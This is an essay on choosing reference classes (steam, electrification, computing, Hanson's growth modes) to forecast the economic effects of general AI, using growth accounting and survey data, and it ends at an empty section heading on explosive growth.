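# Choosing reference classes for forecasting the economic transition to general AI

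## What a reference class is and why the choice matters

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the current one that a forecaster can use their outcomes to predict it. A family wondering how long a new kitchen will take can ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Those kitchens are the reference class, and the base rate is how often or how fast something happened in that class. People who forecast the economic effects of general AI (AI that can do nearly all the economically useful mental work people do) reason the same way from steam power, electricity, computers, offshoring and sometimes the domestication of animals. These precedents suggest very different speeds, so the forecast depends heavily on which of them the forecaster picks.

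### Inside and outside views

The standard illustration comes from a team that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with in 1976 to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) tell the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, an article on how decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past (the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage). After about a year of work, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months the team would need to finish a complete draft for the ministry of education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had started from nothing, and to say how long they had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could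 recall none of the rest taking less than seven more years or more than ten. He saw no advantage in Kahneman's team, which he thought was, if anything, slightly below average.

The team carried on and finished about eight years later. Kahneman adds in a later account, *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the ‘inside view’*, that the ministry had lost interest by then and nobody ever used the textbook.

The team's 18 to 30 months came from the inside view, a forecast based on the details and causes of the case itself, here the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. The expert's seven to ten years came from the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. Minutes before he recalled the other teams, he had written down an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's. Kahneman explains that the team had written the easy chapters first and had not allowed for the divorces,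 illnesses and quarrels with officials that later stopped work for long stretches. Each such event was unlikely, but over several years at least one was very likely.

One anecdote is weak evidence, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the expert's forecast "surely a fluke". He argues only that the record of a reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, provided that the forecaster has chosen the class well. The forecaster can then adjust that estimate for the details of the case. In his example, if all one knows about a woman is that she lives in New York City, the best guess of her height is the average for women there. The guess should go up if one learns that her son plays centre for his high school basketball team.

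### Roads, and the problem of the right class

In construction the condition is fairly easy to meet. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes how the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi turned Kahneman's idea into a procedure for the British Department for Transport. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and similar enough to the new project for a real comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. For roads the class held 172 completed projects, four-fifths of which had overrun their budgets by 32% or less. A planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of overrun therefore adds 32% to the estimate, which raises the budget for a £100 million motorway to £132 million. A planner who will accept an even chance of overrun adds 15%. The planner may add less only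 with evidence that this team estimates costs better than the teams in the class did.

The choice of class matters even here. The British scheme classed guided buses on wheels as roads and guided buses on tracks as railways. To keep the risk of going over budget at one in five, it added 32% to the estimate for a road and 57% to the estimate for a railway, so a £100 million bus project got a budget of £132 million or £157 million depending on what the buses ran on. The department could defend this division because it had enough finished projects to test whether the risks within each class were statistically alike.

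Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A sixty-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the class of sixty-year-olds, the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, and each gives a different chance that she will live to ninety. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But there may be good figures for smokers and for marathon runners and almost none for people who are both, in which case his advice doesn't settle which class to use. Narrowing the class until it contains only the woman herself leaves no statistics at all.

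Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability each face a version of the reference class problem, so treating a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid it. A person's degree of belief about the marathon runner still depends on which facts about her that person starts from.

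The more recent *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who predicts a great many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for any individual case. The tools could therefore help an insurer or a transport ministry. The arrival of general AI in the economy is an individual case, with no similar events to average over.

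### General AI and general purpose technologies

Placing general AI in a reference class requires some agreement on what it is, and there is little. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

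For an economic forecast, it helps to define general AI by the work it can do rather than by whether it is creative or conscious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, similarly focuses on systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This is a slightly lower bar than "nearly all" mental work, and it might cover manual work too. Small changes in wording matter a lot. The review cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for the full automation of labour until 2116.

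Part of that gap may come from a distinction that Sarma and colleagues emphasize. A capability first exists in a laboratory, later enters products and workflows, and only after that shows up in productivity or employment. A computer scientist who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. Historical precedents such as electrification give little help in predicting when a laboratory will build general AI, but they are quite useful for estimating how long factories and offices will take to reorganize around it.

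"Transformative AI" is often defined as AI that changes the world as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. A forecaster who starts from that definition has chosen the reference class before looking at any evidence, because the definition already includes the size of the effect.

The rival class is general purpose technologies, meaning technologies that most industries use, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions. The idea goes back to the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples and semiconductors and computers as current ones. The third condition matters most economically. It means that improvements in the technology also make research more productive in the industries that use it.

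The boundaries of this class are unclear. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, list six identifying characteristics, including a wide range of uses, crude beginnings and the absence of close substitutes. The last excludes the felt-tipped pen, which the historian Alexander Field had mockingly offered as an example of a general purpose innovation. They concede that membership is a matter of degree. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, but there was no obvious moment when it changed. Economists also disagree about how many general purpose technologies there have been. Some count only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while others find a handful in every period.

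Bekar and colleagues define the class by a technology's characteristics and leave out its effect on growth, which avoids the circularity of "transformative AI". The class still has a subtler bias, because it contains only successes. They observe that a technology with the right potential never joins the class unless it becomes efficient enough for wide adoption, and that hydrogen fuel cells have so far failed to do so. It is as if Kahneman's expert had recalled the teams that finished in seven to ten years and forgotten the 40% that gave up. A forecaster can use the record of general purpose technologies to see how long the successful ones took, but needs another source for the odds that a promising technology becomes one.

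It is unclear whether general AI belongs in the same reference class as steam and electricity. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, draws the lesson from general purpose technologies that broad changes usually unfold very gradually, slowed by many kinds of friction. He adds that if AI came to replace human labour in most domains, its closest analogues would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. The choice of class therefore depends on how much human work AI ends up replacing, which is a large part of what the forecast is meant to estimate.

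### How little a handful of cases can show

Both classes are very small. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) uses three cases (steam, electricity, and information and communications technology), and Garfinkel's alternative has two. Even if a class is perfectly chosen, so that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, the new case is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all the cases by speed. With *n* past cases there are *n* + 1 places, so the chance that the new case is faster or slower than every past one is 2/(*n* + 1). The same formula gives about 1% for a road compared with 172 others, but one half for a technology compared with three.

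The usual warning about the outside view matters much more for economies than for motorways. Flyvbjerg grants that the method may miss outcomes with no historical precedent, and that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. He can treat both problems as minor because most building projects use well-known technology. Even for infrastructure, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice of class as "both art and science". For economies, with only three cases, the choice rests mostly on judgement.

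Forecasters should probably use historical precedents for general AI, but with a range of outcomes that extends well past the fastest and slowest of them. Sarma and colleagues write that general AI is unprecedented and that historical analogies are therefore of limited value. Yet when they consider how long the gap between a capability and its economic effects might be, they begin with the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. Then they give reasons to expect a shorter gap: software spreads through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and capable AI might help with its own deployment. They start from a base rate and adjust it, much as Kahneman recommends. A forecaster who refuses every precedent has only the inside view, like the curriculum team that estimated 18 to 30 months.

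### Growth accounting

Comparing precedents also takes a common unit. Economists usually ask how much a technology added each year to the growth of labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and they answer with a method called growth accounting. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied it to the British steam engine; Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, sets out the version that economists had already used for computers. A technology's contribution is the sum of two products:

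contribution = (*s* × *k*) + (*g* × *a*)

Here *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of the technology's equipment, and *k* is the yearly growth of that equipment per hour worked. In the other product, *g* is the equipment-making industry's share of output, and *a* is the yearly growth of that industry's total factor productivity, the part of its output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

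Suppose that computers earn 2% of national income and that the stock of computers per hour worked grows by 10% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to labour productivity growth of 0.2 percentage points a year. Suppose also that computer makers account for 1% of output and that their total factor productivity grows by 5% a year, which adds 0.05 points. The total is 0.25 points a year, so if labour productivity grew by 1.75% a year, computers would account for one seventh of that growth under this method.

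The method uses the income share as a weight because it assumes competitive markets, where equipment earns what it adds to output. If computers earn 2% of income, 1% more computers should yield about 0.02% more output.

The term for the producing industry is often harder to measure, since old statistics rarely record it. Crafts estimates it from prices. In 1900 prices, a year's use of one steam horsepower cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. The saving of £3.9, multiplied by 9.659 million horsepower, comes to £37.67 million, or 1.84% of British GDP. Over forty years, that is roughly 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

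The method has two gaps that affect every comparison built on it. First, it doesn't credit the technology with gains that other industries get without paying for them, such as those manufacturers made by redesigning their factories after electric motors had replaced steam. Those gains are counted in the total factor productivity of the rest of the economy. Second, it can't show how fast productivity would have grown without the technology. In the example above, growth without computers need not have been 1.5%, because firms might have spent the money on other machines.

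A further difficulty is that general AI could push *s* far above anything in the record of steam or computers. While a technology earns 2% of national income, even 50% annual growth in its equipment gives only one point from the first product. But most national income in rich countries is pay for work. If AI systems took over a large part of that work, some of the pay would go to the systems' owners instead, raising *s*.

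## Stating the forecast and listing the candidate precedents

Before choosing precedents, a forecaster has to write down the question, specifying the outcome, the country, the time horizon, and the condition (what the forecaster assumes has already happened). Published forecasts about AI often differ on several of these at once, so they look more contradictory than they are.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects some examples. A projection made with the Wharton Budget Model has AI raising American productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The economist Anton Korinek models an economy after general AI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. These figures are compatible, because the first is a total gain over about ten years, or roughly 0.15 percentage points a year, and the second is a yearly rate in a world where general AI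 already exists.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

"What will AI do to the economy by 2035?" is an unconditional question, and the answer has to allow for the chance that general AI does not arrive in time. "What follows once general AI is on sale?" is a conditional one. If *p* is the probability that general AI arrives, a simple rule connects them:

unconditional forecast = *p* × (growth with general AI) + (1 − *p*) × (growth without it)

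Karger and colleagues ran a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 that asked for forecasts of US economic outcomes in 2030 and 2050, including GDP growth, total factor productivity and the share of adults in the labour force. Respondents first gave all-things-considered forecasts, then forecasts conditional on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also said how likely each scenario was. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

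The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median growth forecast was 2.5% a year unconditionally and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. If those medians were averages, the rule above would put growth in the other 86% of cases at about 2.3%. A forecast close to the historical trend can therefore come from people who expect very capable AI to have a large effect but doubt they will see it, or from people who are sure it is coming but expect it to have little effect. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. Historical precedents are mainly evidence about the economic effects.

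The wording of the condition matters as much as its probability. Respondents had to treat the scenarios as descriptions of what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, and to decide how far regulation, habit and integration work would delay its use. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe an extreme scenario in which GDP growth rises to 15% a year, compared with the 3.5% that Karger's economists forecast. But that scenario assumes that AI already performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Because much of the diffusion is assumed, precedents for slow diffusion are of little use in assessing the scenario.

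History can help answer a question such as how fast output per hour will grow in the United States ten, twenty and forty years after general AI first sells for less than the cost of the people who now do the work. Output per hour is a better outcome to forecast than GDP because AI may change how many people work. In the rapid scenario, economists expect labour force participation to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. With population and hours per worker unchanged, that alone would lower GDP growth by about half a percentage point a year and hide some of the productivity gain.

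### Four quantities to ask of every precedent

To compare a steam engine with a computer, or either with a wave of imports, the forecaster needs the same measurements from each. Four are enough for most purposes:

- Years to half of eventual users: the time from the first commercial sale until half of the people or firms that will ever use the technology are using it.
- Productivity lag: the years between first commercial use and a visible rise in economy-wide productivity growth.
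- Peak addition to yearly growth: the number of percentage points that the technology added to productivity growth each year in its best decade.
- Share forced to adjust: the share of workers, industries or places that had to find new work, new methods or a new trade because of the change.

The first three measure speed and the last measures breadth, which don't always go together. For example, a change may add almost nothing to national growth and still ruin the economies of a few dozen towns.

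The adoption measure uses "eventual users" because many technologies never reach everybody. If 60% of factories end up installing a machine, the halfway mark is 30%. Nobody knows the final number for a new technology, so we can't work out ChatGPT's halfway mark from its 100 million users in two months. Some widely used technologies never produced a visible rise in productivity. Their productivity lag should be entered as "none", because leaving them out makes the average lag look shorter than it is. The share forced to adjust counts people who had to change, so it is usually lower than exposure, which counts the tasks that a machine or a foreign worker could do.

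### When the clock starts

A productivity lag gives a date only if one knows when to start counting. Sarma and colleagues put the lag for electrification at two to four decades. The table applies both ends of that range to four possible starting points for AI.

| Starting event | Year | Visible after 20 years | Visible after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest | 2012 | 2032 | 2052 |
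| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2022 | 2042 | 2062 |
| General AI arrives (an early guess) | 2030 | 2050 | 2070 |
| General AI arrives (AI researchers' median in a 2023 survey) | 2047 | 2067 | 2087 |

With a 40-year lag, the choice of starting event moves the forecast by 35 years. Only one of the eight dates falls before 2035. Other starting events are also defensible. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) dates the technical breakthrough to 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also traces chatbots back to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. A 40-year lag starting with ELIZA would have ended in the 2000s.

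Starting from the wrong kind of date can make a forecast worse. For example, a forecaster can't add a 40-year lag to the 2023 survey's date for the full automation of labour, because that date already includes the time firms need to put the technology to use. Sarma and colleagues note that the survey's date came forward from 2164 in the previous round to 2116.

The precedents also lack clear starting dates. Bekar and colleagues write that in empirical work the starting date of a general purpose technology "must be somewhat arbitrary", because each is a long accumulation of inventions. One well-known comparison starts the electrical era in 1894 and the information technology era in 1971. Others start electricity with the practical dynamo of 1867, and the historian Alexander Field argues that the steam turbine was the invention that mattered for commercial power. If productivity growth picked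 up around 1920, the lag was 53 years from the dynamo and 26 years from 1894.

The best approach available is to measure the lags for AI and for earlier technologies from the same kind of event. Since general purpose technologies begin crude, lags measured from the first commercial sale of a steam engine or a computer correspond better to 2022 than to the arrival of general AI, which would be a mature product. But nobody can reorganize an office around a machine that does nearly all its mental work until the machine exists. A reasonable compromise is to measure the lag from both dates and treat the results as the ends of a range. If general AI arrives in 2030, firms will have had eight years of practice with its predecessors, and a 40-year lag puts the visible rise between 2062 and 2070. If it arrives in 2047, the range is 2062 to 2087.

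### The candidates

The next step is to list possible precedents before finding out the timeline each implies. Once the forecaster knows that one implies 40 years and another ten, it is hard to judge how closely each resembles AI without thinking about those numbers.

The list of 24 general purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations*, the 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, covers all of history and is a good place to begin. Ten are older than the factory: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron, the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing. The other fourteen include steam, railways, electricity, the motor car, mass production, the computer and the Internet.

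What the list includes is partly a matter of taste. Reviewing the book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asks why it includes ships but not screws, when almost any mechanical device uses screws. He thinks this comes from confusing inputs that have many uses, such as electric power, with products that have many uses, such as a ship that can carry any cargo. He also doubts that "factory production" is specific enough to be a technique.

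Baily and colleagues print a version of the list as a table of sixteen examples, leaving out eight entries, including the domestication of animals. Someone who began from their table might never think of domestication, although it is one of the few cases in which people handed a large amount of work to other creatures that could act on their own.

Baily and colleagues also sort technologies by how long their effect on growth lasts, which the longer list does not do. One of their three examples is the light bulb, which made work safer and easier to see. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once everyone had it, output per hour stayed higher but growth returned to its old rate. If a technology like this raises output per hour by 5% over twenty years, it adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth over that period and nothing afterwards.

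The electric dynamo represents general purpose technologies. Replacing a factory's belts and shafts with wires and motors saved energy, which gave growth a temporary boost, as the light bulb did. Motors also let firms lay out their factories differently, which produced a series of further boosts. Growth stays higher for as long as new boosts overlap with old ones. The compound microscope represents inventions that make research more efficient, which Baily and colleagues expect to raise growth for a sustained period. They conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but not that growth will rise soon, since firms have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies. They also allow that generative AI may matter no more than earlier computing advances, whose effects are already in the trend.

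This sorting is useful because the peak addition to growth does not indicate how long the peak lasts. The categories are less tidy than the three examples suggest. Baily and colleagues mention that demand for light bulbs led to central power stations, so even the light bulb does not fit purely in its own category.

Several writers have proposed less common precedents. Fang, Tao and Li (2025) compare AI to language and writing in *Closer to Language than Steam*. They argue that AI lets people do some of their reasoning outside their heads, as writing let them store memory there. As a reference class, this comparison gives a forecaster almost no data, though it may be a good description of what AI is for. Nobody recorded how many Mesopotamians could write in each decade, and the paper's equations define a threshold for a "productivity revolution" without estimating any of the quantities in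 it. Fang and colleagues themselves expect AI to spread far faster than its predecessors did.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, combines three precedents: nuclear technology for the risks, the Industrial Revolution for the reorganization of work, and fifty years of personal computers, the Internet and mobile phones for the pattern of adoption. His table of historical upheavals also includes events that are not technologies, such as the Black Death, which made labour scarce, whereas general AI would presumably make it more abundant.

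As that table shows, the class need not consist of inventions. When firms move work to cheaper workers abroad, people at home face a competitor that does their tasks for less, yet offshoring isn't on any list of general purpose technologies. A workable short list takes industrialization, electrification, computing and the domestication of animals from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list and adds offshoring and import competition. It leaves out writing and nuclear weapons because the surviving records are not enough to estimate the four quantities. The domestication of animals barely meets this requirement, which favours recent changes in rich countries that kept statistics.

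### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side keeps returning to the class that supports its own answer. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes three classes for the arrival of AI that can improve itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had come true 0% of the time. The economist Robin Hanson put it among the rare jumps to a faster mode of growth. Farming economies doubled about every 860 years and industrial ones now double about every 15, and Hanson extrapolated from such jumps to a next economy that doubles every one to two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would have two members, the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution.

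The three classes predict, respectively, that nothing will happen, that growth will be enormously fast, and that something will happen that can hardly be called growth. Yudkowsky complains that, whatever happens, somebody could say afterwards that it had obviously resembled their example all along. He accepts the outside view for a student who plans to finish homework eight days early and has finished one or two days early every time before, because the past cases resemble the new case as closely as they resemble each other. Where they don't, he would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

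Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant to end the discussion with one extrapolation, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He argued that forecasters should be judged on how well grounded their categories are and how those categories have performed before, and that "intelligence" and "self-improvement" are also categories that leave out detail. This seems right, so a forecaster can't escape the problem by giving up precedents. *Multitudinous outside views*, another LessWrong essay, illustrates the opposite difficulty, which is including too much detail. To estimate how long the ruler of a small nuclear state will live, one can narrow the class from dictators to dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but that class has no other members.

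People can draw different forecasts from the same data by choosing different cases. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether general AI will transform society rest more on views of history than on technical facts. One of their examples is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who grants that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but takes the whole succession of technologies as his case, which looks exponential. An older forecast gives reason for caution about this approach. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and wrote in 1909 that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

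Economists show signs of the same habit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of Karger and colleagues' survey, sorts the reasons respondents gave for their growth forecasts. Economists explaining why growth would stay near its trend pointed to the decades that passed before electrification, cars and personal computers raised productivity. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 wrote instead about scientific breakthroughs and a radically altered economy. The survey can't show whether respondents chose their argument or their forecast first.

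Writing down the candidate precedents early lets other people see which ones were later dropped. It also helps to state the rule for including a precedent, record the same four quantities for each, and keep those with inconvenient values. These steps don't identify the right reference class, but they make it harder to add a new precedent after seeing the results.

### Technologies that disappointed

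Another problem with the list, which writing it down early doesn't fix, is that it contains only successes. Suppose ten inventions once looked equally promising, and three of them added half a percentage point a year to growth at their peak while the other seven added nothing. Only the three are on the list, so a forecast based on it would give the next promising invention half a point, though the average over all ten is 0.15 points.

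Correcting for this requires a list of what people thought promising at the time, and no one seems to have compiled a good one, though fragments exist. Bekar and colleagues say that observers recognized the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early on, while computers and the Internet surprised people who had built them for narrow purposes. The list of 24 includes nanotechnology as a technology of the twenty-first century, which was a prediction when the book came out. Economists' models have also begun to allow for failure. In one that Bekar and colleagues review, a potential general purpose technology can fail if inventors do not develop enough supporting components.

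Selection also makes the lags look shorter than they are. A technology that will succeed after eighty years looks like a failure in its fiftieth, so the list of successes includes too few slow ones. Hydrogen fuel cells may be such a case. A forecaster who uses only completed successes will tend to expect too large an effect too soon.

How much this matters depends on what the forecast assumes. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance that general AI never becomes good or cheap enough. A forecast that starts from general AI already on sale for less than human workers cost can leave out that chance, but it still has to account for cases like the laser. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general purpose technology because astronomers, shops and hospitals all depend on them for things that nothing else can do. Yet lasers never caused the economic upheaval that most such technologies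 brought. Bekar and colleagues say this is because lasers fitted into the existing economy, so hardly anyone had to reorganize to use them.

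## What industrialization predicts

Industrialization gives two opposite forecasts, depending on what one counts as the event. If the event is the spread of the steam engine, the forecast for AI is a slow start and modest gains. Steam took about eighty years to make much difference to British productivity, and even at its peak it added less than half a percentage point a year to growth. If the event is the rise in the growth rate of the whole economy, the forecast is that growth could become many times faster. World output doubled about every 900 years when most people farmed, and it now doubles every two or three decades.

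### Steam as one technology

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts estimates how many percentage points steam added to the yearly growth of British labour productivity from then on:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
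| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity growth during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution peaked nearly a century after Watt's patent, and two-thirds of that peak contribution came from railways, which began in earnest with the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites an estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had never invented his engine.

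Steam power spread slowly mainly because early engines burned too much coal. Watt's low-pressure engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that had taken the older Newcomen engine about 30, but for most users a water wheel was still cheaper. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one steam horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines cut the coal to 5 pounds, but they needed much stronger boilers. Cornish tin mines adopted them early because coal was very expensive there. Textile mills found them worth buying only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The yearly cost of a horsepower then fell to £13.4 in 1850, £8.0 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910.

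The adoption of steam power followed its price. Britain had 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, when steam first matched water power, then about 2 million in 1870 and 9.7 million in 1907. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills had almost half of this capacity, while farms and most services had hardly any.

Much of the eighty-year lag was therefore a wait for a better engine. If a forecast starts with general AI already on sale for less than human workers cost, general AI would be closer to the high-pressure engine of the 1840s than to Watt's. Stationary engines came close to their largest contribution within about ten to thirty years of the Lancashire boiler. Railways complicate the comparison because they were a new use of steam that needed its own investment, equal to 30% of GDP by 1855.

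Crafts's figures leave out the unpaid gains that steam brought to other industries, which he thinks were negligible before 1850 and perhaps much larger afterwards. For example, the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, supplied smoother power that helped factories grow. Including such gains would raise the peak above 0.38 points and make the delay look even longer.

### Engels' pause

The history of steam also gives reason to worry about wages. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept up with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Allen named the period of stagnation "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Some groups fared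 far worse, such as the many hand-loom weavers who worked 18 hours a day for collapsing wages when mills mechanized weaving.

Kishtainy explains the pattern with two effects from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines take over tasks, which reduces the demand for workers and labour's share of income. New technologies also create tasks that people do better than machines, such as those of engineers and telephone operators. The second effect became stronger in the later nineteenth century, and wages rose.

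According to University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), an account of his 2021 paper, Crafts argues that wages in early industrial Britain grew slowly because productivity grew slowly, not because of technological unemployment. Some occupations shrank and others appeared. He rejects the popular belief that the period shows how badly new technology hurts workers. In his 2002 paper, he adds that Britain's population was growing quickly at the time, and that new technology let the country support it without a fall in living standards.

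Crafts's own growth figures help show how much the two accounts differ. They imply that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1831, or about a fifth over the half-century, and roughly three times as fast over the next forty years. If wages didn't rise before 1831, workers missed a gain of about a fifth. That is a real loss, but growth was too slow in those years for employers to have shut workers out of a boom.

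Crafts shows that steam isn't a case of fast productivity growth with stagnant pay. But it isn't a case of fast growth with rising pay either, so we can't use it to predict who would gain if general AI raised output quickly while taking over most existing tasks. Steam's history suggests that a national average can look tolerable while particular trades collapse.

### Hanson's growth modes

The view of industrialization as a change in the growth rate comes mainly from Robin Hanson, who used it to forecast an economy that doubles every week or two. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Direct estimates go back only a century or two. For earlier times, economists estimate output from population, since most people lived close to subsistence.

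The curves have three stretches of steady growth, which Hanson calls modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people foraged, and about every 909 years once farming dominated. For industry, Hanson's preferred model gives a doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth became about 246 times faster with farming and 144 times faster again with industry. He adds an earlier speedup of about 150-fold, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the foraging population. If the next speedup is as large as one of these, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

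The forecast depends heavily on the 6.3-year doubling time, but the world economy has never doubled that fast. In Hanson's data it was doubling about every 15 years. His preferred model arrives at 6.3 years by treating the present as the middle of a long change, in which industrial growth overtakes the older kind only in 2020. He also fitted a simpler model that adds separate exponential curves together. In that model, industrialization consists of two smaller steps, first to a doubling time of 58 years and then to 15. The four past steps then imply a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Doubling in four years would mean growth of 19% a year, which is extraordinary but far slower than doubling every fortnight. The two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%.

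Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold. The simpler model forecast 35-fold growth, while the preferred model forecast 22-fold, mainly because it dated the change to industrial growth too late. This is a fair test of extrapolating a growth mode that has already started, but not of predicting a new one. Later growth also counts against the preferred model, which implies a rate of about 5.5% a year by 2020 and rising. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts actual growth at about 3% a year since 1900 and describes it as fairly steady in recent times.

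The timing of the next growth mode is harder still to predict. Output doubled about nine times during foraging and between seven and eight times during farming. It has already doubled more than nine times under industry, so by that comparison the next mode is overdue. If industry instead lasts for sixteen doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the next mode would arrive in 2072. In a later version of the paper, Hanson writes that the record only "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

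### Why AI might belong with farming and industry

Most inventions, including writing and computers, had little effect on the growth rate of their era. As Garfinkel argues, AI would be an exception if it replaced human labour in most domains.

Hanson explains the economics behind this condition in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of the economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them barely speeds up overall growth. Wages, however, make up about two-thirds of all income, so a machine that could replace workers would affect the whole economy at once. The supply of workers would no longer depend on how fast people have and educate children, because factories could build machine workers as needed. The cost of these machines would fall as fast as the cost of computing,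 and the larger market for them would fund faster improvement.

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing such an explosion. To explain why human-level AI could be different, Hanson pictures tasks as a landscape, with the most distinctively human tasks on high ground and a rising sea covering the tasks that machines do better. So far the sea has covered a little land at a time, and the remaining human tasks have become more valuable, because people still had to design and sell the cars that machines assembled. If the land then flattens into a wide plateau, a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once. Human-level AI would be such a rise, because a machine about as good as people at one mental task would probably be about as good at many others.

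General AI, which covers only mental work, might not meet Garfinkel's condition alone. Kishtainy points out that much of the economy is physical, and that machines would also have to cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. He cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus suggesting that most conditions for an economic singularity are far from being met. If physical work remained scarce, it would limit total output no matter how much mental work AI could do. The growth-rate reading therefore depends on robots as well as general AI, or on physical work mattering less than its present share of jobs suggests.

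### Forecasts of explosive growth

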